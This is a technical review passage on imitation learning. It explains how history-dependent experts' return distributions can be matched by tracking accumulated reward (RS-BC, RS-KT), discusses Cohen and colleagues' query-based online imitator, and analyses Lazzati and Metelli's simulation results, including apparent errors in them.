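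The probability that all 9,999 demonstrations miss a particular sequence is (1 − 1/10,000)^9,999, or about 0.37. After a missed sequence, the learner can only guess. With two actions, it guesses wrong half the time, averaged over all possible tables, which gives a total variation of 0.37/2, or about 0.18. With seven stages instead of five, 999,999 demonstrations would leave the same error.

To extend this argument from trajectories to returns, Lazzati and Metelli use the reward function from the previous section, which assigns a different power of ten to each combination of state, action and stage, so that every trajectory has a different return. With 11 states and two actions, the largest of these rewards is 10⁻²², and the last action changes the return by less than 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Total variation counts two returns as entirely different however close they are, but the Wasserstein distance between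 any two policies' return distributions in this task is at most about 10⁻²². Even an imitator that acts at random therefore matches the expert almost perfectly in Wasserstein distance.

The Wasserstein distance can also be easy to reduce when the rewards are large. Suppose the expert's table is unchanged, but only the last action is rewarded, with either 1 or 0. The return distribution then depends only on how often the expert takes the action with reward 1. Although 400 demonstrations cover at most 4% of the sequences, they are enough to estimate that frequency with a standard error of at most 0.025. The imitator will often choose a different action from the expert after a particular sequence, but its returns will have nearly the right distribution.

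### Remembering only the accumulated reward

In general, an imitator can match the return distribution if it remembers its accumulated reward, the same number that is enough for an expert maximizing any expected utility. Call a policy reward-tracking if its choices depend only on the state, the stage and the accumulated reward. Write P_h(s,g) for the probability that the expert is in state s at stage h with accumulated reward g, and P_h(s,g,a) for the probability that it also takes action a there. The expert's reward-tracking counterpart takes action a with probability

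m_h(a|s,g) = P_h(s,g,a) / P_h(s,g).

This is the formula for the Markovian counterpart with g added to the state. It averages the expert's choices over all histories that lead to the same state and accumulated reward at the same stage. In the courier example, 20% of shifts reach the bridge with poor earnings and 30% with good earnings. The courier always takes the shortcut when earnings are poor and never when they are good. The formula gives shortcut probabilities of 0.2/0.2 = 1 and 0/0.3 = 0, so the counterpart makes the same choices as the courier.

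Lazzati and Metelli prove that the reward-tracking counterpart has exactly the expert's return distribution, whatever the expert remembers. The proof repeats the induction behind the occupancy theorem, with pairs (s,g) in place of states. If both policies reach each pair at stage h with the same probability, they also take each action there equally often. The action then adds r_h(s,a) to the accumulated reward, so both policies reach each new pair (s′,g′) with probability

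P_{h+1}(s′,g′) = Σ_{s,a} P_h(s, g′ − r_h(s,a), a) p_h(s′|s,a).

After stage H, the accumulated reward is the return. Mannor and Tsitsiklis used the same reasoning for planning. Lazzati and Metelli turn it into a method for imitation by estimating the ratio from demonstrations.

In the three-stage task, the accumulated reward at stage 3 is 1 or 0, depending on the environment's coin flip. The expert always skips when it is 1 and always collects when it is 0, so its reward-tracking counterpart does the same. The counterpart's return is always 1, and the Wasserstein distance from the expert falls from 0.5 to 0.

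A policy can match the expert's returns without matching its behavior. The alternating expert in the ten-stage task tosses a coin once to choose its first action, then switches action at every stage. By stage 3 its accumulated reward is 1 whichever action it started with, so a reward-tracking policy can't distinguish the two cases and tosses another coin. At stage 4, the accumulated reward shows which action that toss selected, and the policy takes the other one. It therefore collects exactly one reward in each pair of stages, and its return is always 5, the same as the expert's. But it can produce 32 different action sequences, while the expert produces only two.

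### Rounding the rewards

The accumulated reward can take a huge number of values. Under the powers-of-ten rewards, every history has a different total, so a policy that tracks accumulated reward can represent any history-dependent policy, and its table of probabilities is as large as one indexed by full histories.

Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to the nearest multiple of a grid width t. If 1/t is a whole number, rounding changes each reward by at most t/2 and each return by at most Ht/2. They then use the reward-tracking counterpart for the rounded rewards, which matches the expert's distribution of rounded returns exactly. Rounding moves the expert's and the imitator's return distributions by at most Ht/2 each in Wasserstein distance, so their true return distributions are at most Ht apart.

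The number of possible totals before stage h is now at most 1 + (h − 1)/t. For 11 states, two actions and five stages, a grid width of t = 0.025 gives an error of at most 0.125 and a table of 8,910 action probabilities. A table for the full history could need more than five million probabilities for the last stage alone. With ten stages, the smaller table has 39,820 probabilities, the full-history table could need about 27 trillion for the last stage, and the error bound on the same grid doubles to 0.25.

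Rounding is safe under Wasserstein distance because it discards only small differences in reward. Suppose the coin flip in the three-stage task pays 0.04 or 0 instead of 1 or 0, and the expert still skips the final reward of 1 after the higher payment and collects it after the lower one. On a grid of width 0.1, both payments round to 0, so the imitator can't distinguish them and collects the final reward half the time. The expert returns 0.04 or 1 with equal probability, and the imitator returns 0, 0.04, 1 or 1.04 with equal probability. Pairing these by rank gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.02. The total variation distance is 0.5, so rounding causes a large error under that measure.

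### RS-BC: counting with a running total

Lazzati and Metelli build two algorithms on these policies. The first, Risk-Sensitive Behavior Cloning (RS-BC), is behavior cloning with the rounded total added to the state:

1. Round the rewards to the grid.
2. Go through each demonstration, keeping a running total of the rounded rewards.
3. For each combination of state, stage and total, count how often the expert took each action.
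4. Use the shares as action probabilities, and choose uniformly at random where there are no data.

When the imitator acts, it keeps a running total of its own rounded rewards and looks up the probabilities for that total. RS-BC doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, and it doesn't need a formula for the reward if the recordings list the reward received at each stage.

The extra memory leaves less data for each estimate. In the earlier example, the courier crossed the bridge on leg five in 50 of the 100 recorded shifts, and behavior cloning used all 50 crossings to estimate one probability. With a grid width of 0.025, there are up to 161 totals after four legs, so many totals would have one crossing or none. A coarser grid puts more crossings at each total but may combine shifts that the courier treats differently.

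For an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, Lazzati and Metelli prove that RS-BC needs at most on the order of

S H⁶ ln(1/δ) (A + ln(1/δ)) / ε³

demonstrations, where A is the number of actions and the expression leaves out smaller logarithmic factors. They set t = ε/(4H), so that rounding uses up at most half of the permitted error. The number of combinations of state, stage and total is then at most of the order of SH³/ε. The rest of the permitted error is for estimation. Returns span a range of H, so a given error in the probabilities can cause an error up to H times as large in Wasserstein distance. The probabilities must therefore be accurate to about ε/H, and this contributes a factor of H²/ε². The remaining factor of H comes from adding up errors over the stages.

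The best cited bound for ordinary imitation, from Foster and colleagues, is on the order of SAH³ ln(1/δ)/ε². Rajaraman and colleagues' bound shrinks faster, almost in proportion to 1/N, but it limits the average error over possible datasets, while the other two hold with high probability for the dataset at hand.

The extra factor of 1/ε in the RS-BC bound comes from the grid, which must become finer as the permitted error shrinks. If every reward is 0 or 1, no rounding is needed, and only h totals are possible before stage h. The same proof then gives a bound of order SAH⁵/ε² for fixed δ. For general rewards, Lazzati and Metelli conjecture that the extra 1/ε is unavoidable, but they prove no lower bound, and they acknowledge that the H⁶ factor may be too high.

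These bounds are worst-case guarantees with large constants. For 11 states, two actions, five stages, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the explicit formula in the proof gives about two trillion demonstrations. Far fewer are enough on randomly generated tasks.

### RS-KT: matching the returns directly

The second algorithm, Risk-Sensitive imitation with Known Transition (RS-KT), requires the transition probabilities and the reward for every state and action, including those that the expert never tried. It uses the demonstrations only to estimate how often each return occurs:

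1. Round the rewards and compute the rounded return of each demonstration.
2. Make a histogram of these returns.
3. Among all reward-tracking policies, find one whose return distribution is closest to the histogram in Wasserstein distance.

The last step is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently even with many variables. Its main unknowns are the probabilities d_h(s,g,a) of being in state s at stage h with total g and taking action a. They must be nonnegative, start from the right state with a total of 0, and satisfy

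Σ_a d_{h+1}(s′,g′,a) = Σ_{s,a} d_h(s, g′ − r_h(s,a), a) p_h(s′|s,a),

where r_h now stands for the rounded reward. This is the equation from the proof above, and it is linear in the unknowns. The probability of each return is a sum of the unknowns at stage H, so it is linear too. The Wasserstein distance is the grid width times the sum of the absolute gaps between the two cumulative curves. To keep the problem linear, the program adds a variable y for each gap x, requires −y ≤ x ≤ y, and minimizes the sum of the y's. The solution gives a policy through the usual ratio, d_h(s,g,a) divided by its sum over actions.

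The same method doesn't find the best Markovian policy. A Markovian policy must use the same action probabilities for every total g, and this constraint involves products of unknown action probabilities and unknown state probabilities, which a linear program can't contain. In this case, giving the imitator more memory makes the optimization easier.

RS-KT needs at most on the order of H² ln(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations, regardless of the number of states and actions, because it uses the data only to estimate the distribution of a single number, the return. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the largest gap between the true cumulative curve and the curve from N independent samples exceeds u with probability at most 2e^(−2Nu²), whatever the distribution. Returns lie between 0 and H, so when the gap is at most u, the area between the curves is at most Hu.

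Apart from rounding, then, the histogram is within Hu of the expert's return distribution. The expert's reward-tracking counterpart is one of the candidate policies, so the policy that RS-KT selects is at least as close to the histogram as that one, and its distance from the expert is at most 2Hu. Rounding adds at most 3.5Ht. With u = ε/(4H) and t = ε/(7H), each part is at most ε/2, and the number of demonstrations required is

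N = 8H² ln(2/δ)/ε².

Lazzati and Metelli's proof ends with 2 in place of 8, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. With 8, the formula gives 2,952 demonstrations for five stages, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, whether the task has 11 states or a million.

The table shows how many times larger each bound becomes, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the task gets harder.

| Method | What it requires besides demonstrations | Twice the states | Twice the stages | Half the permitted error |
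|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behavior cloning (expected return only) | Nothing | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| RS-BC | Rewards | 2 | 64 | 8 |
| RS-KT | Rewards and transition probabilities | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Lazzati and Metelli point out that ordinary imitation needs a number of demonstrations proportional to S even when the transition probabilities are known, as Rajaraman and colleagues proved. But ordinary imitation usually isn't given the reward. A learner given both the reward and the transition probabilities could also match the expert's average return with a number of demonstrations that doesn't depend on S, because it would only have to estimate one average. So RS-KT's advantage comes from the information it is given about the task, and doesn't show that return distributions are easier to match than averages.

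RS-KT also ignores how the expert obtained its returns. If the courier always avoids a dangerous district, but routes through it would give the same distribution of earnings, RS-KT may send its imitator there. At any combination of junction, leg and total that the demonstrations cover, RS-BC takes only actions that the courier took, so it would not enter the district from there. If someone wants the expert's behavior as well as its results, RS-BC is the safer choice even though its bound is much larger.

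### When the reward is unknown

Both algorithms need information about the reward, but people often turn to imitation learning because they can't write the reward down. Tracking the wrong reward may not help. In the ten-stage task, suppose the imitator of the alternating expert tracks how many times it has collected, but collecting earns reward only at odd stages. The expert's true return is 0 or 5 with equal probability. The imitator tosses a new coin at each odd stage, so its return is the number of heads in five tosses. Its return distribution is about 1.56 away from the expert's, exactly as far as the Markovian imitator's.

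Lazzati and Metelli therefore consider a stricter goal, keeping the Wasserstein distance small for every reward function at once. They prove that on the order of SAH³ ln(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's return distribution to within ε under every reward function. When rewards are rounded to multiples of t, each of the SAH combinations of state, action and stage has one of 1 + 1/t possible rewards, so there are (1 + 1/t)^(SAH) reward functions. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of this number, SAH ln(1 + 1/t).

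This is consistent with the theorem about the expert with the table of 10,000 sequences, even though "every reward function" includes the powers of ten. Each return is a sum of separate rewards for each stage, so no reward function can give a large bonus to one sequence and nothing to sequences that differ from it at a single stage. Mistakes about individual sequences therefore matter much less under the Wasserstein distance.

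If the transition probabilities are also known, a policy that comes as close as possible to all these estimated distributions is within 2ε of the expert under every reward function. For 11 states, two actions and five stages, the formula in the proof gives about 593,000 demonstrations for a final error of 0.5 with δ = 0.05. That is more than the 9,999 in the total variation theorem, but with ten stages the formula gives about 5.2 million, far fewer than the theorem's 999,999,999.

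However, nobody has an efficient way to find this policy. Lazzati and Metelli assume an oracle, a hypothetical procedure that returns the best policy. It has to search all history-dependent policies because, without a known reward, there is no single running total that could replace the full history. Even storing the policy could take an exponentially large table. Their result shows that the demonstrations contain enough information, but it doesn't provide a usable algorithm. They suggest searching a smaller set of policies, which would bring back some restriction bias.

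Partial knowledge of the reward makes the problem more manageable. Suppose the true reward is one of k known candidates. The imitator can then keep k running totals, one for each candidate, and match the expert's return distribution under all of them. The number of combinations of totals grows exponentially with k, and so does the amount of data for this version of RS-BC, whose bound is of the order of

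S H^(4+2k) k² ln(1/δ) (A + ln(1/δ)) / ε^(2+k).

The number of demonstrations RS-KT needs grows only with ln k, but its linear program grows exponentially with k. In the five-stage example with ε = 0.5, having three candidates raises the number of demonstrations from 2,952 to 3,830, but each state can then occur with up to 161³ (about 4.2 million) combinations of totals at the last stage.

In another case, the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, as in Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, and the imitator tracks the total of each feature. If a courier's reward depends on fees and distance driven, for example, a policy that matches the joint distribution of total fees and total distance matches the return distribution for any constant weights. Lazzati and Metelli allow the weights to vary between stages, but their argument works only if the weights are constant.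 The alternating expert is a counterexample. The imitator exactly matches the number of times the agent has collected, which is a feature total. But if the weight is 1 at odd stages and 0 at even ones, the return distributions are about 1.56 apart. With varying weights, the imitator would need a separate total for each feature at each stage, which means remembering the whole history of the features.

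### Other summaries of the past

An imitator could remember many summaries of the history besides the accumulated reward. Lazzati and Metelli sketch a general version of their result that divides the possible histories at each stage into groups and averages the expert's choices within each group. The resulting policy reaches every combination of state and group as often as the expert does, provided that the previous group and the latest state and action determine the new group.

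A courier's highest single fee so far and the set of junctions already visited both meet this condition. Whether earnings so far exceed 2 fails it, even though this is only a yes-or-no fact. A courier who has earned 1.9 and one who has earned 0.3 are both below 2, but a fee of 0.5 puts only the first above 2. To keep this fact up to date, the imitator has to track total earnings.

How much memory the imitator needs therefore depends on what it must match. Putting all histories in one group gives the Markovian counterpart, which matches the average return. Grouping histories by accumulated reward matches the return distribution, and giving each history its own group matches the distribution of whole trajectories. Finer groupings leave fewer demonstrations in each group.

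### Keeping the whole history and asking for help

The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses the whole history without learning a separate entry for each possible history. It starts with a finite or countably infinite list of candidate policies that must include the expert's. It learns while it acts, and can ask the expert to choose an action whenever it is unsure. The method never needs to restart the environment, so it applies even where a mistake could be permanent.

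The imitator gives each candidate a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule each time it sees the expert choose. At each step, it shortlists every candidate whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted candidate gives it, and asks the expert with the remaining probability.

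For example, suppose two candidates are on the shortlist at the bridge. One takes the shortcut with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6. The imitator takes the shortcut with probability 0.6 and the safe road with probability 0.1, and asks the expert with probability 0.3. If both candidates took the shortcut with the same probability, the imitator would never ask.

Let w be the prior weight of the expert's true policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α should be far below w. They also prove that, if q_i is the probability of asking at step i, the expected value of Σ q_i³ over an endless run is at most

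K = A(24/w + 12)/α³.

The imitator may therefore keep asking forever, but less and less often.

Their main result limits how much likelier an event can become when the imitator replaces the expert. The event can depend on the whole trajectory, so it could be a day on which the courier earns less than the rent. If it has probability p under the expert over the first n steps, the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true policy stays on the shortlist is at most

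n²K / (27 [ln X − ln ln(1 + X)]³), where X = (n²K/p)^(1/3) / 3.

This bound goes to zero as p does, but very slowly. It also assumes fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the expert reacts to whether the imitator or the expert chose an action.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each client, the agent decides at random on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, each with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹², or 531,441, candidate policies. A client quits if convinced that the recommendations no longer follow the right probabilities. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator averaged about 487 queries to the agent per run, and no client quit.

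The guarantees are much weaker than this performance. With equal prior weights and the α of 10⁻¹⁴ from the example, K is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although Σ q_i³ could not exceed 32,768 in such a run. The bound on events is below 1 only if the expert's probability of causing the event is less than about 10 to the power −2.7 × 10¹⁹, so it gives no information about any event that an observer could expect to see under the expert.

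However, the method strictly limits the probability of events that the expert never causes. While the true policy is on the shortlist, the imitator takes only actions that the expert might take, so it can't cause an event that is impossible under the expert. The probability of such an event is therefore at most α/w, or about 5 in a billion in the restaurant example. By contrast, the Markovian counterpart in the three-stage task ends a quarter of its episodes with nothing, which the expert never does.

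The method doesn't make an arbitrary expert easy to learn. If the expert in the task with 10,000 sequences could follow any table that assigns one of two actions to each sequence, there would be 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ candidates. With equal prior weights, w would be 2⁻¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Since α has to be smaller than w, K grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, which makes the bounds useless. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a period in which the expert makes every choice, which often raises the weight of the true policy quickly. This would not help much here, because each new sequence reveals only one entry of the table. The method is more promising when the list of candidates is short or the prior favors the kind of rule the expert follows.

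Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses of their results are the choice of α and the requirement that the list contain the expert's exact policy. They offer no general way to estimate w, and they acknowledge that any computational model of a real demonstrator will be somewhat wrong.

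## Simulations: errors that remain as the dataset grows

Lazzati and Metelli compared RS-BC and RS-KT with ordinary imitation methods on randomly generated tasks. According to the theory, as the dataset grows, behavior cloning's error should shrink at first and then level off at the restriction bias, while the error of an imitator that tracks accumulated reward should keep shrinking until only rounding error is left. This happened in most of the simulations, but the size of the remaining error depended heavily on the task.

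### Random tasks and random experts

For each choice of the number of states, actions and stages, Lazzati and Metelli generated 50 tasks, each with its own expert. All episodes of a task begin in the same state. Each combination of state, action and stage has a reward drawn at random from evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. About 70% of these combinations lead to a fixed next state, and the others have random transition probabilities. For each expert, they recorded three separate datasets at each size, from 20 to 10,000 demonstrations. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the expert's and imitator's return distributions and averaged it over the datasets and tasks.

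The simulations couldn't draw an expert at random from all history-dependent policies, because there are too many histories. With two states, two actions and 20 stages, an expert could reach the last stage in about 275 billion ways. Instead, the simulations numbered the states and actions, wrote each history as a list of integers, and multiplied the list by a random matrix to get 16 numbers. A second random matrix, different for each current state, turned these 16 numbers into action probabilities.

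The random experts in these simulations react to their past arbitrarily. One might choose differently after visiting a certain state twice, whether or not those visits earned any reward. An expert with a target or a CVaR goal would base its choices on its accumulated reward, which directly changes how rewards at different stages covary. Random experts' choices depend on accumulated reward only by chance. Risk-averse experts might well have a larger restriction bias, but the simulations didn't include any.

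### MIMIC-MD, a second Markovian imitator

Besides behavior cloning, the comparison includes MIMIC-MD, which Rajaraman and colleagues designed for a learner that knows the transition probabilities but not the reward. It also produces a Markovian policy. It differs from behavior cloning in how it handles states that the demonstrations miss:

1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Wherever the first half contains a state at a given stage, copy the expert's action there.
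3. In the second half, find the episodes that pass through a state missing from the first half, and count how often they go on to visit each state and take each action.
4. Choose actions for the missing states so that the imitator's own frequencies, calculated from the transition probabilities, come as close as possible to these counts.

A courier who strays onto an unfamiliar road can similarly use a map to get back to familiar ones. For deterministic experts, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that MIMIC-MD's shortfall in expected return is at most on the order of S·H^(3/2)/N, while behavior cloning's can be on the order of S·H²/N. MIMIC-MD's last step was originally an optimization over polynomials of degree H, which is hard in general. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) showed in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that this step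 can be rewritten as a convex program and solved efficiently. They also proved that, with three or more states, no method can improve on the factor H^(3/2) in general.

Lazzati and Metelli used this efficient version and extended it to experts who randomize. At every state and stage in the demonstrations, their MIMIC-MD takes each action as often as the expert did. Once the demonstrations cover every state, this is the same formula as behavior cloning, so the two methods should have the same error. In the simulations, their errors were nearly equal. With 10,000 demonstrations, both had an average error of 0.068 on tasks with two states, two actions and five stages. With 20 stages, behavior cloning's error was 0.151 and MIMIC-MD's was 0.150. Knowing the transition probabilities helps at states missing from the demonstrations, but it doesn't reduce the restriction bias.

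With fewer demonstrations, MIMIC-MD usually did worse than behavior cloning. When the expert was Markovian, its error was 1.3 to 1.7 times as large. According to Lazzati and Metelli, this is because behavior cloning is designed to match the distribution of whole trajectories and MIMIC-MD isn't. But with only two states, few states would be missing from the data, so the two methods' objectives should differ little. A simpler explanation is that MIMIC-MD copies from only half the demonstrations, which would multiply the error by about √2, or 1.4.

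### Behavior cloning levels off

The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the expert's return distribution for behavior cloning (BC) and RS-BC, which is behavior cloning with the rounded accumulated reward added to the state. The experts depend on history except where noted, and the grid width for rounding is 0.05.

| Task | Method | 20 demonstrations | 80 | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
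| 2 states, 2 actions, 5 stages | BC | 0.099 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| | RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| 2 states, 2 actions, 20 stages | BC | 0.208 | 0.162 | 0.156 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| | RS-BC | 0.193 | 0.087 | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| 50 states, 5 actions, 5 stages | BC | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| | RS-BC | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 2 states, 2 actions, 5 stages, Markovian expert | BC | 0.085 | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
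| | RS-BC | 0.102 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| 300 states, 5 actions, 5 stages | BC | 0.168 | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.177 | 0.174 |
| | RS-BC | 0.169 | 0.168 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.166 |

On the smallest tasks, most of behavior cloning's improvement comes between 20 and 80 demonstrations. Increasing the dataset from 80 to 10,000 demonstrations reduces its error only from 0.076 to 0.068. RS-BC's error falls from 0.081 to 0.005 over the whole range of dataset sizes.

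Restriction bias is zero for the Markovian experts, so behavior cloning's error of 0.003 with 10,000 demonstrations is all estimation error. If the estimation error is about the same for the history-dependent experts, whose remaining error is 0.068, then by the triangle inequality their average restriction bias is between 0.065 and 0.071.

The error of 0.068 is modest, at less than 3% of the average five-stage return, which is about 2.5 because rewards average about 0.5. In Lazzati and Metelli's three-stage task, the bias is 0.5 when the expert's return is always 1. An expert that reacts to its past at random causes a much smaller error in a Markovian imitator than one constructed to cause a large error.

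Even a Wasserstein distance of 0.068 allows the CVaR at level 0.05 to differ by as much as 1.36. Because the tables report only the Wasserstein distance, they don't show whether the Markovian imitators had more or fewer bad episodes than their experts.

The error also varied widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.058, almost as large as the average. With 50 tasks, the standard error of the average is about 0.008, so behavior cloning almost certainly did worse than RS-BC overall. But individual tasks probably ranged from almost no restriction bias to well over 0.1.

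### Longer episodes and more states

Behavior cloning's final error rises from 0.068 with five stages to 0.151 with 20. Lazzati and Metelli conclude that the limits of Markovian policies become more pronounced over longer horizons. That is true of the absolute error, but returns can be four times as large with 20 stages. Divided by the number of stages, the error falls from about 1.4% to 0.8%.

The error grew by a factor of 2.2, close to the square root of 4. The counterpart's distance from the alternating expert also grows roughly with the square root of the number of stages, while its distance from the repeating expert grows almost in proportion to that number. Two episode lengths are not enough to establish a growth rate, but the figures are what one might expect from experts whose reactions to the past change from stage to stage and partly cancel out. The error could grow faster for an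 expert with a persistent habit, such as always being cautious after a bad start.

By contrast, the error was smaller in simulations with more states. With 50 states and five actions, behavior cloning's final error was 0.018, about a quarter of its error with two states. In another simulation, with 20 states and three actions, it was 0.028. A likely reason is that with only two states, many histories lead to the same state at the same stage, and a Markovian policy has to treat them all alike. Histories merge less often with 50 states and mostly deterministic transitions, so the current state contains more information about the past. Since the number of actions changed too, the simulations don't isolate the effect of adding states.

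### Cases where the restriction costs little

On the 50-state tasks, behavior cloning and RS-BC have nearly equal errors up to 80 demonstrations (0.058 and 0.059), because estimation error hides the restriction bias. RS-BC's advantage appears only with more data and is clear by 1,000 demonstrations. Someone with 80 demonstrations of such a task would gain nothing on average from tracking the accumulated reward, and couldn't tell from the errors at that size that behavior cloning's error was about to level off.

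If the expert is Markovian, tracking the accumulated reward makes imitation slightly worse. RS-BC's error is about 25% larger than behavior cloning's for most dataset sizes, because RS-BC divides the same demonstrations among many possible reward totals. Behavior cloning's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N here, so the increase is equivalent to losing about a third of the data. This loss is small compared with the possible gain, since behavior cloning's final error is more than 13 times RS-BC's with a history-dependent expert on tasks of the same size.

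### The puzzling result with 300 states

On the 300-state tasks, the errors of behavior cloning and RS-BC both stay near 0.17 from 20 demonstrations to 10,000. Lazzati and Metelli attribute this to a shortage of data, since both methods need more demonstrations as the number of states grows. They use the result to illustrate the advantage of RS-KT, whose guarantee doesn't depend on the number of states.

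A shortage of data doesn't explain these errors well. With 300 states, 10,000 demonstrations provide an average of 33 visits to each state at each stage. With 50 states and the same grid, number of actions and number of stages, 1,000 demonstrations provide only 20. Yet RS-BC's error was 0.166 with 300 states and 0.016 with 50. An error caused by too little data should also shrink as the data increase, even if slowly. Here, 500 times as many demonstrations made no real difference, although every episode starts in the same state and the first action should soon be easy to estimate. Something else is probably keeping both errors high, so this result is weak evidence about either method.

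Lazzati and Metelli didn't run RS-KT on these tasks because its linear program would have taken too long. They measured the error of the histogram of returns that RS-KT tries to match. The error fell from 0.169 with 20 demonstrations to 0.008 with 10,000. That is a factor of about 21, close to the factor of about 22 expected if the error is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations.

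They infer that RS-KT's own error would be at most twice the histogram's, or 0.016 with 10,000 demonstrations. This leaves out rounding, which could add as much as 0.25 on this grid. The histogram supports the claim that a few hundred episodes are enough to learn an expert's return distribution, however many states there are, but it doesn't test how well RS-KT finds a policy with that distribution.

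### Rounding

Rounding rewards had little effect on RS-BC but sometimes had a large effect on RS-KT. In the main simulations, rewards were multiples of 0.03 and the grid width was 0.05, so most rewards changed slightly when rounded. Lazzati and Metelli also ran tasks whose rewards lay exactly on the grid, and others with a very coarse grid. The next table gives the errors with 10,000 demonstrations.

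| States, actions, stages | Grid width | Rewards on the grid? | BC | RS-BC | RS-KT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.065 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 0.05 | No | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 0.5 | No | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.106 |
| 2, 2, 20 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.144 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| 2, 2, 20 | 0.05 | No | 0.151 | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| 20, 3, 5 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
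| 50, 5, 5 | 0.05 | No | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

RS-KT does almost as well as RS-BC when rewards are on the grid, but it can lose its advantage over Markovian methods when they aren't. On the 50-state tasks it finished slightly behind behavior cloning, and with the coarse grid it was worse than behavior cloning at every dataset size.

On a grid of width 0.5, rewards of 0.3 and 0.7 both round to 0.5. RS-KT only has to match the distribution of rounded returns, so it may choose an action with reward 0.3 whenever the expert would choose one with reward 0.7. RS-BC takes each action as often as the expert did in the same state, at the same stage and with the same rounded total. As a result, with enough data it also matches the expert's occupancy measure, and therefore the expert's average return, even on a coarse grid.

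The simulations also suggest that the theoretical guarantees are very conservative. Under the formula for RS-KT, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 74,000 demonstrations of a five-stage task. In the simulations, RS-KT had an average error of 0.049 after 80 demonstrations on the smallest tasks, with a grid width of 0.05.

### Are the distances on the original reward scale?

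One remark in the paper makes the units of all these figures uncertain. Lazzati and Metelli write that with the coarse grid, RS-KT tends to reach the worst-case rounding error of Ht/2, which they put at about 0.2. But with H = 5 and t = 0.5, Ht/2 is 1.25. Dividing the returns by the number of stages would reduce it to 0.25, so the reported distances may be on a scale from 0 to 1.

The histogram errors rule this out. For N independent returns between 0 and 1, the share that are at most x differs from the true probability by no more than 1/(2√N) on average, whatever the value of x. The area between the two cumulative curves is therefore also at most 1/(2√N) on average, which is about 0.11 for 20 returns. Rounding could add at most 0.025 on that scale, which raises the limit to about 0.14. Lazzati and Metelli report a larger error, 0.169, for 20 demonstrations.

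The distances are therefore in the original units, in which the reward for a single stage is at most 1. The figure of 0.2 appears to be a mistake. RS-KT's error of 0.106 on the coarse grid is less than a tenth of the worst case.

### The best Markovian policy is missing

Behavior cloning and MIMIC-MD both approach the expert's Markovian counterpart, so their final errors measure the restriction bias. Lazzati and Metelli correctly write that these two methods are biased because they rely on Markovian policies. But the methods' final errors give only a rough upper limit on the minimum Markovian error, because another Markovian policy might come closer to the expert's return distribution. For the alternating expert, a fixed schedule reduces the error from 1.23 to zero. The random experts also randomize their actions, so a Markovian policy that randomizes less might come closer to some of them.

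Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this gap. They say that without an efficient way to find the best Markovian policy, it may be difficult to measure how much better history-dependent policies are on random tasks. But a direct search looks feasible for their smallest tasks. These have one starting state, two states at each later stage and two actions, so a Markovian policy consists of only nine probabilities. Each task has at most 512 possible trajectories, few enough for a computer to calculate the return distribution of any such policy exactly. A numerical search started from many different policies would at least give a better upper limit than 0.068.

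### Memory or knowledge of the reward?

Unlike behavior cloning, RS-BC and RS-KT use the past and have access to the reward. Lazzati and Metelli credit both advantages for the improvement. The simulations don't show how much each contributes, because they include no imitator that uses the past without access to the reward.

On the smallest tasks, an imitator could use the full history. There are at most 256 combinations of history and current state at the fifth stage, so 10,000 demonstrations would provide about 39 examples of each on average. Behavior cloning on full histories would then probably get close to the expert's return distribution under any reward function. With 20 stages, there are far too many histories for the demonstrations to cover. Comparing RS-BC with full-history behavior cloning at both lengths would show how much of RS-BC's advantage comes from keeping only the relevant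 part of the history.

Such additions would take little computing time, since all the simulations together took only hours on a laptop processor. *Reformulating Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, a 2026 workshop version of the same work, describes the same simulations, so it isn't an independent check. Lazzati and Metelli list the lack of real-world data as a limitation. Their tasks all have small, fully recorded sets of states and actions, and the experts weren't based on real people's decisions.

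## Experiments with neural-network imitators

Some researchers have trained neural networks to copy an expert's attitude to risk, and others have given robot imitators memory. These experiments don't compare the returns of a history-dependent expert with those of its Markovian counterpart, so they provide only indirect evidence about restriction bias.

### Matching an expert's worst episodes

Santara and colleagues (2018) found that the worst episodes of an imitator trained by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) could be far worse than its expert's, and proposed risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL) as a remedy. In both methods, the discriminator network assigns a cost to each state-action pair, with higher costs for pairs less like the expert's. GAIL reduces the imitator's average total cost per episode, and RAIL also reduces the average over its most costly episodes, which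 is a CVaR.

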